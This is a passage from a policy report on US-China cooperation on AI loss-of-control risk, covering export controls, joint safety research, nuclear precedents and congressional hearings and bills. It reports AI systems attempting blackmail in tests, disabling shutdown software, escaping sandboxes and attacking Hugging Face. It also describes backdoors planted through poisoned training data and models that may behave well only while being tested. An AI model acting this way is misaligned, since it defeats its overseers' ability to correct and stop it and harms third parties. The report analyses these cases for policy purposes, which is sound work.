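| Deterring American AI Model Theft Act | Identify foreign companies that illicitly distill American models | Makes copying slower |
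| Chip EQUIP Act | Keep subsidized American factories from using equipment from foreign entities of concern | Very little |

### Chinese chips and Chinese safety work

Critics have long said that controls make China build its own chip industry faster. After the November rule, Tencent's president, Martin Lau, said that Chinese companies would eventually have to rely on domestic chips. Feith replies that China came to dominate solar panels, batteries and electric cars without comparable American controls, and that its drive for self-reliance began long before the chip rules. Beijing's response when Washington allowed H200 sales supports him, because Chinese officials kept most of the chips out, partly to help domestic manufacturers.

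Even so, a company that cannot buy or rent Nvidia's chips has a stronger reason to help Huawei improve. Feith says Huawei is falling further behind. Nvidia's best chips are five to eight times as powerful as Huawei's, and he cites a forecast that the gap could reach 17 times by 2027. If the riskiest systems arrive within a few years, as Amodei expects, a delay now is very valuable even if China becomes self-sufficient later. If they are 15 years away, the United States may lose its influence over Chinese computing before it needs that influence most.

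Another worry is that Chinese laboratories short of compute will cut safety work before they cut training. This seems likely, since American companies with far more chips have also let their safety checks fall behind. But testing a finished model needs little compute. The 750 chips that a Chinese company can still rent without triggering the license requirement could run a great many simulated attacks like the UK AI Security Institute's. Research that trains models to see how they go wrong needs more. BIS reviews applications case by case, so it could license extra compute for such research, though it would need a way to check that the laboratory did not use the extra compute to make its models more capable.

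Controls may also encourage Chinese companies to publish their models' weights. A company without enough chips to serve customers around the world can still win users by letting them run the model on their own machines. Publishing weights would undermine the aim of limiting how many people operate dangerous systems. But a chip shortage cannot be the only reason for open release. Meta had plenty of chips when it published the weights of its Llama models, and Alibaba kept its large Qwen 4 model closed despite its shortage.

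### Trust, and American laboratories

Triolo's most serious charge is that the controls have blocked, and will keep blocking, an international system for AI safety. China's response to the November rule gives this some support. Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026) quotes a Commerce Ministry spokesperson who said the rule departed from what Trump and Xi had agreed, and who threatened countermeasures.

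Two days after that statement, the two presidents met in Shenzhen and promised closer cooperation on AI, according to the Chinese account in The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*. They had also agreed on the incident channel in September, almost four years after strict controls took effect. Triolo was therefore wrong to expect that controls would prevent any progress, but he may still be right that they limit it. A direct line for warnings requires little trust, while inspections of data centers would require Beijing to believe that Washington was not looking for new ways to hold China back.

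The controls also do nothing to prevent a loss of control in America, and they may make one slightly more likely. The January rule protects American customers' share of factory capacity, so some chips that China does not get will go to American laboratories. To that extent, the controls move compute between countries instead of reducing the total. This makes the world safer only if American laboratories use the compute more carefully than Chinese laboratories do, and there is little evidence of that.

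Even a successful delay lowers the risk only modestly by itself. Suppose, for illustration, that the risk of losing control is 1 percent a year once Chinese laboratories have sufficiently capable systems, and that the American risk is 2 percent a year. Delaying the Chinese systems by two months avoids about 0.17 percentage points of risk, once. Reducing the American risk by a tenth avoids 0.2 points every year. Defenders of the controls can reply that the United States can do both, and that a delay is worth more if researchers use it to find safety methods that Chinese laboratories later adopt. This is a good reply, but most of the benefit would then come from the research and the sharing.

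### What would count as evidence

The November rule could test whether the safety defense is right about developers. It requires data centers that rent large amounts of compute to Chinese companies to have licenses by mid-February 2027, and Lau expects it to affect Tencent's training schedule. If the defense is right, Chinese companies should postpone or cancel large training runs, and their best models should fall further behind during 2027. If they keep pace with much less compute, chips matter less than the defense implies. An effect of two months would be hard to detect, though, because the gap has varied by much more than that since 2023. American companies are also trying to stop distillation, so if the gap widened, it would be unclear which measure was responsible. Records of training runs that Chinese laboratories planned but did not carry out would be better evidence than benchmark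 scores.

A wider American lead over China would show that the world was safer only if American companies used it to delay a release or a training run for safety reasons. The bargaining argument would be stronger if Beijing accepted a safety commitment in exchange for chips and weaker if Washington sold Blackwells without asking for one. The verification argument holds only if the two governments use chip records to check an agreement before most Chinese training moves to Huawei's chips. The clearest evidence against the claim that export controls lower the risk would be a serious loss of control at a Chinese laboratory that had cut its safety work to save compute.

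## What can rivals do together without helping each other's AI advance?

Export controls may slow Chinese laboratories down, but they don't help anyone there keep an AI system under control. American researchers could help with that and learn from Chinese ones in return, though the exchange might also make the other side's AI more capable. Joint work between rivals makes sense if it meets four conditions:

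1. It lowers the risk of losing control.
2. It reveals little that would speed up the other side's AI.
3. It exposes no vulnerabilities in either country's systems.
4. Each side can check that the other is keeping its word, or has no need to.

*In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) explains the conditions on capability and vulnerability. Joint research could advance AI everywhere, or help one rival more than the other. It could also expose secrets about other technology, such as the weak points of a country's digital infrastructure, or let a partner hide a backdoor in shared software. Bucknall and colleagues did not try to measure the benefits of cooperation, so a project could avoid all these dangers and still do nothing to reduce the risk of losing control of AI.

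A 2015 agreement between the US and China shows why rivals need commitments they can check. In *How Trump and Xi Can Do AI Safety*, Jay Kimmel, a former US diplomat, recalls that both governments promised not to steal trade secrets by hacking "with the intent of" helping their companies. Neither trusted the other to judge intent, and the agreement did not last.

### Common ground on paper

For *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* (2025), Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues read 44 policy and company documents, 30 Chinese and 14 American, in their original languages. They tagged 430 passages by the risk or policy discussed and rated how closely the two countries agreed on each topic.

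Siddiqui and colleagues found strong agreement between Chinese and American documents on making AI reliable, telling users how it works, consulting outside groups and using AI to improve safety. Agreement was moderate on dangerous capabilities, cybersecurity and model testing. It was weak on risk assessment, disclosure and restrictions on inputs such as compute, which a deal to limit AI development would probably need. There was some concern in the Chinese documents about systems that copy themselves or evade oversight, but far more in the American ones.

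These findings are dated. The researchers collected the documents in April 2024, before China's regulators began writing about loss of control, so the findings probably understate Chinese concern today. Most of the American passages came from the executive branch, and many were from President Biden's AI order, which President Trump revoked. Siddiqui and colleagues also caution that talks on common ground would not necessarily do the most good. For example, both countries want reliable products, but a reliability standard for chatbots would do little about an AI agent that works against its operators.

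### Five kinds of joint work

| Joint work | Lowers the risk? | Speeds up a rival's AI? | Exposes vulnerabilities? | Needs checking? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incident warning | Yes, if warnings come early | Hardly | Only if it describes unpatched flaws | Little | Passes |
| Evaluation methods | Yes, if they test for loss of control | Some do | Tests of hacking skill may | Results do, methods don't | Passes in part |
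| Shared danger thresholds | Only if laboratories stop at them | No | No | Yes | Passes as a definition, fails as a limit |
| Verification technology | Indirectly, by making limits possible | Hardly | Inspections may | Both sides can examine the tools | Research passes |
| Research on control | Potentially the most | Often | Sometimes | Little | Monitoring passes, most training methods fail |

Rivals can warn each other about AI incidents without revealing how they train their models, because a warning need only describe what has already gone wrong. The US and Chinese governments have agreed to set up a channel for such warnings but have yet to decide when to use it. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Paul Triolo suggests that a likely trigger would be an AI agent gaining unauthorized access to websites in either country. Kyle Chan of Brookings expects the governments to focus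 on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital.

The July attack on Hugging Face would meet Triolo's threshold but probably not Chan's. Triolo's might produce too many warnings, given how many organizations OpenAI alone has had to notify. But a threshold based on harm would miss a model that had copied itself abroad but not yet done damage. A better trigger might be that the developer can no longer stop the system.

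Triolo adds that both countries would first need domestic rules requiring companies to report serious incidents. Otherwise, officials could pass on only what companies chose to tell them. A warning that explained exactly how agents had broken in would also give the other government a flaw it could exploit. The sender could instead describe the signs of a break-in and withhold the method until engineers had patched the flaw. The recipient could then check the warning by searching its own networks for those signs.

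But the other side may not answer. Kimmel recalls that in 2023, after a Chinese balloon crossed the United States, the Chinese military did not connect the US defense secretary's call on a crisis line. Technical staff who exchanged routine notices might be more likely to respond than officers waiting for political permission.

**Evaluation methods.** Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent expects the two governments to exchange "best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release", according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), from the Russian state outlet Sputnik. Some of those practices would help a rival improve its models. To find out the most a model can do, testers use techniques that improve its performance. For example, telling a model to "think step by step" raised scores on many tasks, and Bucknall and colleagues note that developers have since built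 the instruction into some reasoning models. A graded test of hacking skill also gives a developer a target to aim for.

Sharing a test of whether a model accepts shutdown reveals much less. An American laboratory could repeat Fangcun AI's shutdown test on its own models without learning how DeepSeek trained the model Fangcun tested. Each country could test its own models and share only the method. Developers might train their models to pass a published test, so each side should keep some test questions private.

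Rivals would first have to agree on what they were testing for. Siddiqui and colleagues found that a Chinese state-linked academy classed hazardous chemicals under "content security", alongside gambling and pornography. American officials were instead asking whether AI made it easier to build a weapon.

**Shared danger thresholds.** In 2024, Chinese and Western scientists proposed several "red lines" at a meeting in Beijing, part of the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS). Under their *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence*, an AI system could not replicate or upgrade itself without people's explicit consent and help, and it could not "unduly increase its power and influence".

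Governments could adopt this wording without revealing anything, but it would be hard to enforce. "Unduly" is as open to dispute as "intent" was in 2015. A company could also approve an entire program of automated AI research in advance and claim that a person had authorized every improvement.

A numerical threshold would be clearer. If both countries agreed not to release any agent that disables its shutdown software more than once in 1,000 tests, a developer would need about 3,000 tests without a failure to be 95 percent confident of meeting that standard, because 0.999³⁰⁰⁰ is about 0.05. Developers could afford that many tests, but foreign officials could not repeat them on a model whose weights were secret. A model that recognized the test might also behave well only during the test. For now, thresholds are more useful for deciding what deserves a warning than when a laboratory must stop.

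**Verification technology.** A verification tool checks a claim that one side has made, such as how much compute it used to train a model. Bucknall and colleagues consider this one of the less risky areas for joint research, because checking such a claim seldom requires new knowledge about building AI. Each country would also trust a tool more if its own engineers had helped design it.

The engineers might still hide a backdoor that lets their country fake compliance. Bucknall and colleagues suggest publishing the code and paying outsiders to find flaws. Inspectors could also learn about a data center's security while counting its chips. The Open Skies Treaty dealt with a similar problem by letting countries fly unarmed aircraft over one another's territory with certified sensors of an agreed resolution. An AI equivalent might be a device that reports how much compute a training run used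 but nothing about the model. These tools lower the risk only once governments agree on something to verify. But they will take time to develop, which is a reason to start before there is an agreement.

**Research on keeping systems under control** could reduce the risk most, but it is hard to separate from research that makes AI more useful. Bucknall and colleagues give the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback, a safety technique that also improves performance. People judge a model's answers, and developers train the model to give more of the kind those people prefer. Similarly, a method that made agents follow orders more reliably would help safety researchers, but also any army that wanted to use the agents. A shared computing cluster has the same problem, because its chips could be used to train dangerous systems as well as to study them.

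Bucknall and colleagues think that rivals could jointly test the systems that monitor and restrain AI models without the risks of testing the models themselves. In *Trump-Xi Summit in Beijing Should Make Shared AI Risks a Priority*, MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) also favor a shared set of control practices, including ways to keep agents inside safe environments. Agents at laboratories in both the United States and China have gotten around limits on internet access, so each side could use the other's list of escape routes once those routes have been patched.

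Even training methods might be worth sharing if loss of control were the only concern. Suppose, using invented figures, that Chinese laboratories face a 1 percent yearly risk of losing control once their systems are capable enough, and that an American method halves this risk but brings those systems forward by two months. The earlier start adds about 0.08 percentage points of risk, but the method then removes 0.5 points a year, so it lowers total risk after two months. An official worried about Chinese military power would still object to the two-month gain. The safety benefit also depends on what the laboratory does next, since better safeguards may encourage it to deploy less mature systems sooner.

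### Lessons from nuclear safety

In the early 1960s, the United States gave the Soviet Union the basic designs of permissive action links, which were simple locks for nuclear weapons. Americans could explain the locks without revealing sensitive information about the weapons. The exchange also needed no inspections, since the Soviet government had its own reasons to prevent an unauthorized launch.

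Later cases were less straightforward. *Keep your enemies safer* (Ding 2024) studies American nuclear safety cooperation with the Soviet Union, Russia and China, including cases where it failed. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz 2025) summarizes the study as showing that more complex safety technology requires closer technical cooperation and more trust, because each side risks exposing secrets.

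Some AI safeguards resemble the early locks. For example, a rule that a person must approve any new administrator account can be explained without describing the model it restrains. Training a model to be honest is more like the complex technology, because the method is part of how the developer builds the system. Unlike a nuclear lock, which did not make a Soviet bomb more powerful, a safeguard that makes an AI agent more obedient often makes it a better product.

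Another precedent is the Joint Verification Experiment of 1988, in which American and Soviet scientists measured nuclear explosions at each other's test sites to show they could check a treaty limit on the size of tests. The treaty entered into force two years later. Compute is a less stable measure of danger than explosive yield. If better algorithms each year triple what developers can do with the same compute, a compute limit would have to fall by two-thirds annually to hold capability steady.

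Sullivan (2026), President Biden's former national security adviser, points out other differences from arms control in *China and America must get serious about AI Risk*. The same AI model can serve science and war, competing private companies lead American development, and experts disagree about how far AI will go. Arms control mostly dealt with threats between states, but a misaligned system could threaten both superpowers at once. This shared threat gives them more reason to cooperate, though the other differences make cooperation harder.

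More ambitious cooperation may be harder to agree on. In 1946, the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, which would have put dangerous nuclear work under international control, but the Soviet Union rejected it. One study in Hatz's review attributes the rejection to Soviet suspicion that the plan would lock in American dominance. Beijing could reasonably suspect the same of an AI agreement that froze both countries' capabilities while the United States was ahead.

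### What scientists have agreed

Scientists have gone further in unofficial talks, known as Track II dialogues, than their governments have in official ones. The research group Concordia AI counts 12 such dialogues on AI safety between China and the West. The best known is the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), whose founders include Andrew Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin from China, Stuart Russell from the United States and Yoshua Bengio from Canada.

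An IDAIS meeting in Venice later in 2024 proposed ways to enforce that year's red lines. Its statement, reproduced in Noema's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good*, called on developers to show their own governments that their systems would not cross them. Countries could make access to their markets conditional on meeting global standards. In 2025, scientists meeting in Shanghai again called for red lines and for research on systems that are safe by design, according to Concordia AI's *Special Edition*.

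In 2026 the emphasis changed. Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026) describes a statement mainly about misuse. The signatories warned that within a year, people with little technical skill would have some of the cyberattack abilities of states. They mentioned loss of control as one of the challenges ahead. They signed before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, so they might rank the risks differently now. The Singapore AI Safety Institute's *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), published in the month of the attack, has a separate section on assessing loss-of-control risk.

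These statements do not bind any laboratory, and people who attend such meetings are probably more worried than their colleagues. But unofficial talks can help prepare official ones. MacCarthy and Schonander credit a dialogue that Brookings and Tsinghua University began in 2019 with helping to prepare the first AI talks between the US and Chinese governments, held in Geneva in 2024.

### Competing and cooperating at once

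In *America First Meets Safety First*, Brundage and Werner (2025) call for a "dual-track strategy" in which the United States competes hard in AI while working with China to prevent catastrophe. They think export controls can only delay China from getting very powerful AI, so the United States will eventually need Chinese safeguards to work. Both countries want humanity to survive, but they disagree about who should gain power from AI. Brundage and Werner also admit that safety and capability are too closely connected to separate completely.

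Their most demanding recommendation is to reassure Beijing that the United States does not mean to use AI to undermine the Communist Party's rule. If Chinese leaders thought American AI threatened their survival, they might cut corners on safety or even go to war. But they might find the reassurance hard to believe from a government that was also restricting China's access to chips. As a more tangible gesture, Brundage and Werner suggest that Washington pay to patch flaws in open-source software that both countries use.

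Sullivan takes a similar position. While in office he worked to keep the American lead, and he argues that intense competition makes diplomacy more necessary. He also knows that diplomacy is slow. The two governments needed more than a year to agree on a short statement that people should control decisions to use nuclear weapons.

Safety cooperation and competition can interfere with each other. The Korea Times' *The art of not making an AI safety deal with China* (2026) reports that a social media account linked to China's state broadcaster warned that safety talks could become another attempt to contain the country. The column recommends keeping safety separate from the economic contest and aiming only for each side to understand what the other fears and is doing about it. That is sensible, but some disputes are about security rather than economics. Tsinghua CISS, a Chinese security research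 center, notes that Alibaba banned its staff from using Claude after a Chinese government database reported what it called a backdoor in the model. If each country regards the other's AI as a spying tool, its engineers will hesitate to install the other's safety software.

### Doubts about talking to Beijing

Skeptics expect China to gain more from talks than the United States would. As Kimmel summarizes their case, Chinese negotiators have little reason to concede anything, long talks can delay new measures, and a joint statement lets Beijing present itself as a responsible power. The two sides may also use the same word differently. An American engineer might use "controllable" to describe AI that accepts shutdown, while a Chinese official might mean AI that does not depend on foreign technology.

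Delay is a worry only if Washington suspends something during the talks. It did not in November, when it restricted Chinese companies' access to rented compute even though the AI dialogue had begun. Propaganda is a real but small drawback, and the United States can also present itself as responsible. Whether Beijing would learn too much depends on the topic. It would learn little from a warning or a shutdown test but could learn a great deal from joint work on hacking tests. American researchers would learn something too, especially if Chinese laboratories shared unpublished incidents.

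Nobody can yet reliably confirm that a rival has stopped a secret training run, so skeptics are right to distrust any agreement that depends on such confirmation. Rivals can still exchange warnings and share methods, since neither requires it.

Former US officials also tend to share the skeptics' low expectations. Kimmel asked former US negotiators and people active in Track II dialogues to rate 12 topics for feasibility and value. The negotiators gave only two topics a better than even chance of productive talks: nuclear risk, and using new AI models to fix flaws in open-source software. The Track II group was more hopeful about nearly every topic, which may reflect expertise in AI or less experience of failed negotiations. VOA reported that Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, told a panel that the modest results of September's summit may be close to the most that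 relations allow. He still thought talks could help both governments understand the risks.

The topics with the highest combined scores for feasibility and value were biosecurity controls on models, dangers from non-state groups, nuclear risk, and AI-assisted chemical, biological and nuclear threats. Most of these concern misuse, so officials who start with the easiest topics could make progress for years without discussing what to do when an AI system escapes its developer's control.

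## How did Congress receive the argument?

Members of both parties have warned that people might lose control of AI, but by December 2026 Congress had done little about it. The closest it had come to a law on the subject was a section of a defense act that requires senior Pentagon officials to plan for much more capable AI. Proposals that would bind AI companies had not passed.

The clearest record of how members reacted is the June 25, 2025 hearing "Algorithms and Authoritarians: Why U.S. AI Must Lead", held before the House Select Committee on competition with the Chinese Communist Party. According to Zvi's *Congress Asks Better Questions*, the forecaster Peter Wildeford called it "the most AGI-serious Congressional discussion in history". Zvi thought most of the discussion assumed that winning was what mattered.

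### The witnesses' case

Mark Beall, who co-wrote the Gladstone plan, told the committee that the United States was in two races. The first was with China for economic and military advantage. The second was toward superintelligence, and he called it "humanity against time" because people might lose control of such systems. He thought any country that developed superintelligence, particularly a hostile one like China, could cause a crisis.

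Beall wanted Congress to set up a classified program to measure the risks of losing control of AI and of its weaponization. If uncontrollable systems seemed imminent, he said, the United States should consider narrow talks with China on safeguards each side could verify, while competing hard on everything else. But he also warned of AI "in the wrong hands" destroying electric grids and emptying bank accounts, which sounds like misuse. A member who remembered only that warning could reasonably conclude that the solution was to keep AI away from China.

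Clark, the Anthropic co-founder, said winning the race was necessary but not sufficient, because "we have to get safety right". He cited Claude's attempted blackmail in a test as a risk that the United States could manage at home but not in China.

Clark's evidence for that contrast was about misuse. His written statement, *Testimony of Jack Clark* (2025), reported that DeepSeek's updated R1 model refused only four of 24 dangerous questions about biological weapons, while two Claude 4 models refused 12 and 13. He did not compare how well American and Chinese companies controlled their own systems.

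Another of his figures supports the opposite view. When Anthropic asked models to speed up the training of another AI model, the updated R1 achieved a median improvement of 8.5 percent, compared with 200 percent for Claude Opus 4. Beall told the committee that the danger begins when AI can build its own successors. If so, the American company was much closer to the danger than the Chinese one.

The third witness, Thomas Mahnken, runs the Center for Strategic and Budgetary Assessments, a defense think tank. He feared that Americans would move too slowly because they were "worrying about all the things that could happen", and suspected that nobody in China was having a similar conversation about risk. But Chinese regulators had written about loss of control nine months earlier.

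### A shared danger, a Chinese danger or a race

Jill Tokuda, a Hawaii Democrat, came closest to the shared-vulnerability argument. She asked whether China or Russia might lose control of their own systems, with global consequences "regardless of whether we get our own houses into order". She also asked whether a loss of control by any country, including the United States, could create an independent AI actor that everyone would have to deal with. Her time had run out, so she asked for written answers. The official transcript has a space for them but does not include any.

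Raja Krishnamoorthi of Illinois, the committee's senior Democrat, treated AI both as a danger to the two countries and as a threat from China. He played a film clip, which he said was from *The Matrix*, of people fighting a rogue AI army. He said that neither American nor Chinese AI should be released "until we know it is safe", and that he was working on an AGI Safety Act to make artificial general intelligence follow human values and obey the law. He also warned that China was trying to dominate AGI, which would "inevitably seek to surveil and suppress us". The bill he and the chairman introduced that day would bar federal agencies from using Chinese and Russian models, which might protect government data but would not help anyone control an AI system.

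Neal Dunn, a Florida Republican, brought up the blackmail test of an American model and asked whether he should worry that his own computer might turn on him. Clark said no, because American companies study such behavior and publish what they find. He added that Americans would not know if Chinese models behaved the same way, and that severe risks could come from China.

Dunn then asked whether Chinese AI could behave well for six months and then change. Clark said a model can hide a "sleeper agent", and that one of Anthropic's teams would need about a month to test for one. "I am not sure I feel a lot better," Dunn replied.

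The conversation began with something Claude had done and ended with what Chinese models might do, a shift Clark encouraged. His reassurance also looks weaker now, because Anthropic did not discover until August 2026 that one of its models had broken into outside systems in January.

Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, understood that AI might soon do its own research, sometimes in ways that people could not control. He asked how the United States could use this ability while keeping it from China, and which red line the Chinese must not be allowed to cross. Beall answered that the line was AI that could build its successors, and he did not limit it to China. Clark said that nobody would want an AI that occasionally attempts blackmail to design the next one. Moran said he absolutely agreed with Beall, then returned to the need to win the race.

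Dusty Johnson, a South Dakota Republican, said that the testimony had probably "scared the hell out of many of these committee members". But he feared that attention to safety would slow the country down. Clark disagreed, and compared AI to cars, which people buy partly because they have seat belts and airbags. "I want to believe you are right," Johnson replied. He then asked Mahnken whether too much emphasis on safety could slow the United States down, and Mahnken said, "Absolutely."

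Clark's comparison works for safety that customers want. A business will pay more for an agent that doesn't delete its files. But if an agent escapes and attacks strangers, much of the harm falls on people who never bought it, so its developer has less commercial reason to prevent this. The training pauses at OpenAI and Anthropic in 2026 also showed that safety work can cause delays.

The chairman, John Moolenaar, a Michigan Republican, did not mention loss of control. He described AI as the center of a new Cold War and asked mainly about chip smuggling, export controls and skilled immigration. Ritchie Torres, a New York Democrat, was at least as committed to winning the AI race. He called for the urgency of the Manhattan Project and predicted that the first country to reach superintelligence would set the rules for everyone else.

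Seth Moulton, a Massachusetts Democrat, wanted an international agreement like the Geneva Conventions to limit dangerous uses of AI. He was less worried about American conduct, telling the witnesses, "The concern is China." Mahnken thought such an agreement was a long way off.

Beall and Clark also made a case for regulation that a member focused on winning could accept. Beall said an accident had led the government to overregulate nuclear power, and that sensible federal rules for AI could prevent the same mistake. Clark agreed that an accident might lead to extreme rules if there were no federal framework. But when Ro Khanna, a California Democrat, suggested mandatory outside checks for high-risk AI, Clark said it was too early to require them. He wanted experts to agree on standard tests first, ideally within a year.

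### A bill to require testing

Three months later, Senators Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, proposed a testing program much like the one Beall had requested, but mandatory. Their *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* would apply to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The Energy Department would have 90 days to set up a program to estimate how likely such models are to escape control, deceive their operators or help an adversary build weapons. Developers would have to take part and hand over their code, training data and model weights on request. The fine for refusing would be at least $1 million a day.

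The bill defines loss of control very broadly. That definition would be a poor basis for declaring an emergency, but it makes more sense for collecting data, since small failures may be early signs of larger ones.

The senators would require companies to participate in the tests, but a company that did so could release a model even if it performed badly. Congress would receive a plan for permanent oversight within 360 days, which could recommend licensing. The department would also develop options for preventing or managing superintelligence, including nationalization, if it seemed likely to arise.

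The bill treats loss of control mostly as a problem for American regulators. It mentions foreign adversaries in connection with weapons, and it would hardly affect a Chinese laboratory that kept its model in China. It also doesn't require companies to report incidents as they happen, so OpenAI would not have had to tell the department about its agents' attack on Hugging Face unless the department asked.

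According to LegisLetter's *S. 2938* (2025), the bill was referred to the Senate Commerce Committee on the day the senators introduced it. That was still its latest action in June 2026. In Raw Story's *Clueless Capitol Hill jolted as latest tech development deemed too dangerous* (2026), Hawley calls the proposal "pretty modest" and says Congress needs to legislate.

### Planning inside the Pentagon

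Congress passes a defense authorization act every year, so members often attach to it proposals that would be hard to pass on their own. According to Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, writing for the Institute for Law & AI, the act for fiscal year 2026 contained nearly two dozen provisions on AI, many of them meant to speed up its adoption.

One of the others, section 1535, deals with future systems. It resembles *S. 2604* (2025), a bill from Senator Mike Rounds, a South Dakota Republican, that would have created an Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Steering Committee. Congress changed the name to the Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee but kept AGI among the committee's duties.

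Under the text in AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535* (2025), the deputy secretary of defense and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff lead a committee on advanced AI. The committee must develop a policy for AI more advanced than anything that exists, study adversaries' pursuit of AGI, and consider "the capability for humans to override artificial intelligence". It must meet at least every three months and report to Congress by January 31, 2027, with an unclassified version for the public. The section expires at the end of 2027.

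Section 1535 does not use the phrase "loss of control", though the ability to override a system is a large part of control. Its main limitation is that it covers only AI that the Pentagon uses or might face from an adversary, and it places no duties on the companies that train frontier models. The same act directs the National Security Agency to write guidance for protecting AI from theft and sabotage by foreign states, as Lawfare explains. Congress asked a committee to study the other dangers instead of giving an agency a specific task.

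Members proposed more measures for the fiscal 2027 act. With Honor's *FY27 NDAA Initial Submissions Senate* (2026) lists one that would add China's progress toward AGI to the Pentagon's annual report on Chinese military power. Another would make the Pentagon's chief AI officer responsible for addressing threats from AGI. In June, Representative Valerie Foushee, a North Carolina Democrat, submitted to the House Rules Committee an amendment on the risks of advanced AI, including weapons that select targets without meaningful human control.

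The Senate Armed Services Committee approved its version of the act on June 10, with rules requiring human judgment over autonomous weapons and military AI. *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026) notes that the committee also urged the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of these technologies. Such rules could help prevent a passive loss of control but would do little about an agent escaping from a company's test.

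### Proposals after Hugging Face

Senator Bernie Sanders, a Vermont independent, went further than Hawley and Blumenthal. On September 3, 2026, he and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, announced a bill to ban superintelligence permanently and pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency had set safety rules. According to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026), Sanders was the first prominent American politician to seek an outright ban.

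The announcement *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence* cites the attack on Hugging Face and quotes messages that OpenAI's agents sent one another. It says OpenAI took nearly two weeks to discover the breach. OpenAI discovered it nine days after the attack began, though the agents had got online earlier. Sanders and Casar accuse the AI companies of ignoring their own promises to stop if a model became unsafe. That charge was too broad even then, since OpenAI and Anthropic had already paused some training.

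Under the bill, people who built superintelligence could go to prison for up to 20 years, and companies could face what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty". The new agency would supervise the removal of dangerous abilities from AI systems and the destruction of any superintelligence.

The ban defines superintelligence loosely. Sanders and Casar's summary of *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* includes any system that matches human cognitive performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks". Their announcement adds systems that can subvert shutdown commands, so the definition might already cover DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, which often disabled its shutdown software in tests. Hawley and Blumenthal's bill defines superintelligence more narrowly. Under it, a superintelligent system must match people in most domains, work autonomously for long periods, and potentially be able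 to modify itself in ways that could escape human control.

Sanders treats the danger as shared. In *The Existential Threat of AI and the Need for International Cooperation*, he invited leading AI scientists from the United States and China to discuss it together. His bill would make it American policy to seek agreements against superintelligence worldwide, and would allow export controls for the same purpose. A common objection to a pause is that China would carry on alone, and this approach answers that objection only if Beijing agrees. The domestic pause would begin without waiting for an agreement.

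The text of another proposal, the FRONTIER Act, is dated July 22, the day after OpenAI disclosed its role in the attack (Office of Rep. Trahan, *The Frontier Act*, 2026). The bill would involve weighing a model's benefits against its "catastrophic risk", taking into account the likelihood and size of both. This would be hard to do for loss of control, because nobody has a reliable estimate of its probability.

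| Measure | Bearing on loss of control | Last known status by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Defense act for 2026, section 1535 | Pentagon plans for AGI and human override | Law since December 18, 2025 |
| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act | Mandatory tests of the largest models | In the Senate Commerce Committee in June 2026 |
| AGI Safety Act | AGI must follow human values and the law | Krishnamoorthi was working on it in June 2025 |
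| FRONTIER Act | Benefits weighed against catastrophic risk | Text dated July 22, 2026; no known vote |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Permanent ban and temporary pause | Announced September 3, 2026; no known vote |
| Defense act for 2027 | Proposals on AGI and human control of weapons | Unfinished in mid-November 2026 |

It is unclear whether Sanders formally introduced his bill on the day he announced it. His office called it "forthcoming", while the Washington Examiner's *Bernie Sanders introduces bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) treated it as introduced. Any bill not passed by the time the current Congress ends in early January 2027 will lapse and would have to be reintroduced.

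Democrats will control both chambers after the midterms, according to Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026). Disputes over spending and possible military action against Iran, which have little to do with AI, delayed the 2027 defense act.

### Party and committee

Members of both parties raised the danger at the June 2025 hearing. Of the seven Democrats and seven Republicans who spoke, two from each party talked about AI acting against the wishes of the people in charge of it. They were Democrats Krishnamoorthi and Tokuda and Republicans Dunn and Moran. The main testing bill also has a sponsor from each party. Party may matter more for remedies, since the proposed ban came from a Democrat and an independent who votes with the Democrats.

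A committee's subject seems to be a better guide to whom its members blame. On April 16, 2026, the Select Committee heard from Mahmood about China's efforts to steal and sabotage American AI. He described how a Western researcher had planted text in public code repositories. DeepSeek then trained R1 on that text, which gave the model a backdoor that let the researcher get around its safeguards. Mahmood took this as a warning of what Chinese intelligence might do to American models. The case was equally good evidence that both countries share this weakness, since the compromised model was Chinese.

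On the same day, a House Oversight subcommittee held a roundtable on "Artificial Intelligence and American Power". *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI* (Office of Rep. Dave Min, 2026) recounts that Eli Crane, an Arizona Republican, asked whether the AI race might mean "engineering our own destruction". Maxwell Frost, a Florida Democrat, doubted that Congress would act before "the house is on fire". John McGuire, a Virginia Republican, had a different worry about control, that AI might refuse to let American forces kill because it judged the action immoral.

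Opinions varied even at the roundtable. Eric Burlison, a Missouri Republican, marveled at an automated factory and asked how districts could attract AI companies. Robert Atkinson, founder of a technology think tank, did not expect AI to kill everyone but urged the government to fund safety research seriously. Beall, who had warned the Select Committee about superintelligence, warned that inaction on national security could cost the country its lead.

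The comparison is rough, because committee leaders choose the topics and witnesses, and members who worry about China may seek seats on a committee about China. Votes would normally be better evidence, but Section 1535 passed as a small part of a defense act, so a member could support the act without having any view on whether people might lose control of AI.

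## How did the Biden and Trump administrations receive the argument?

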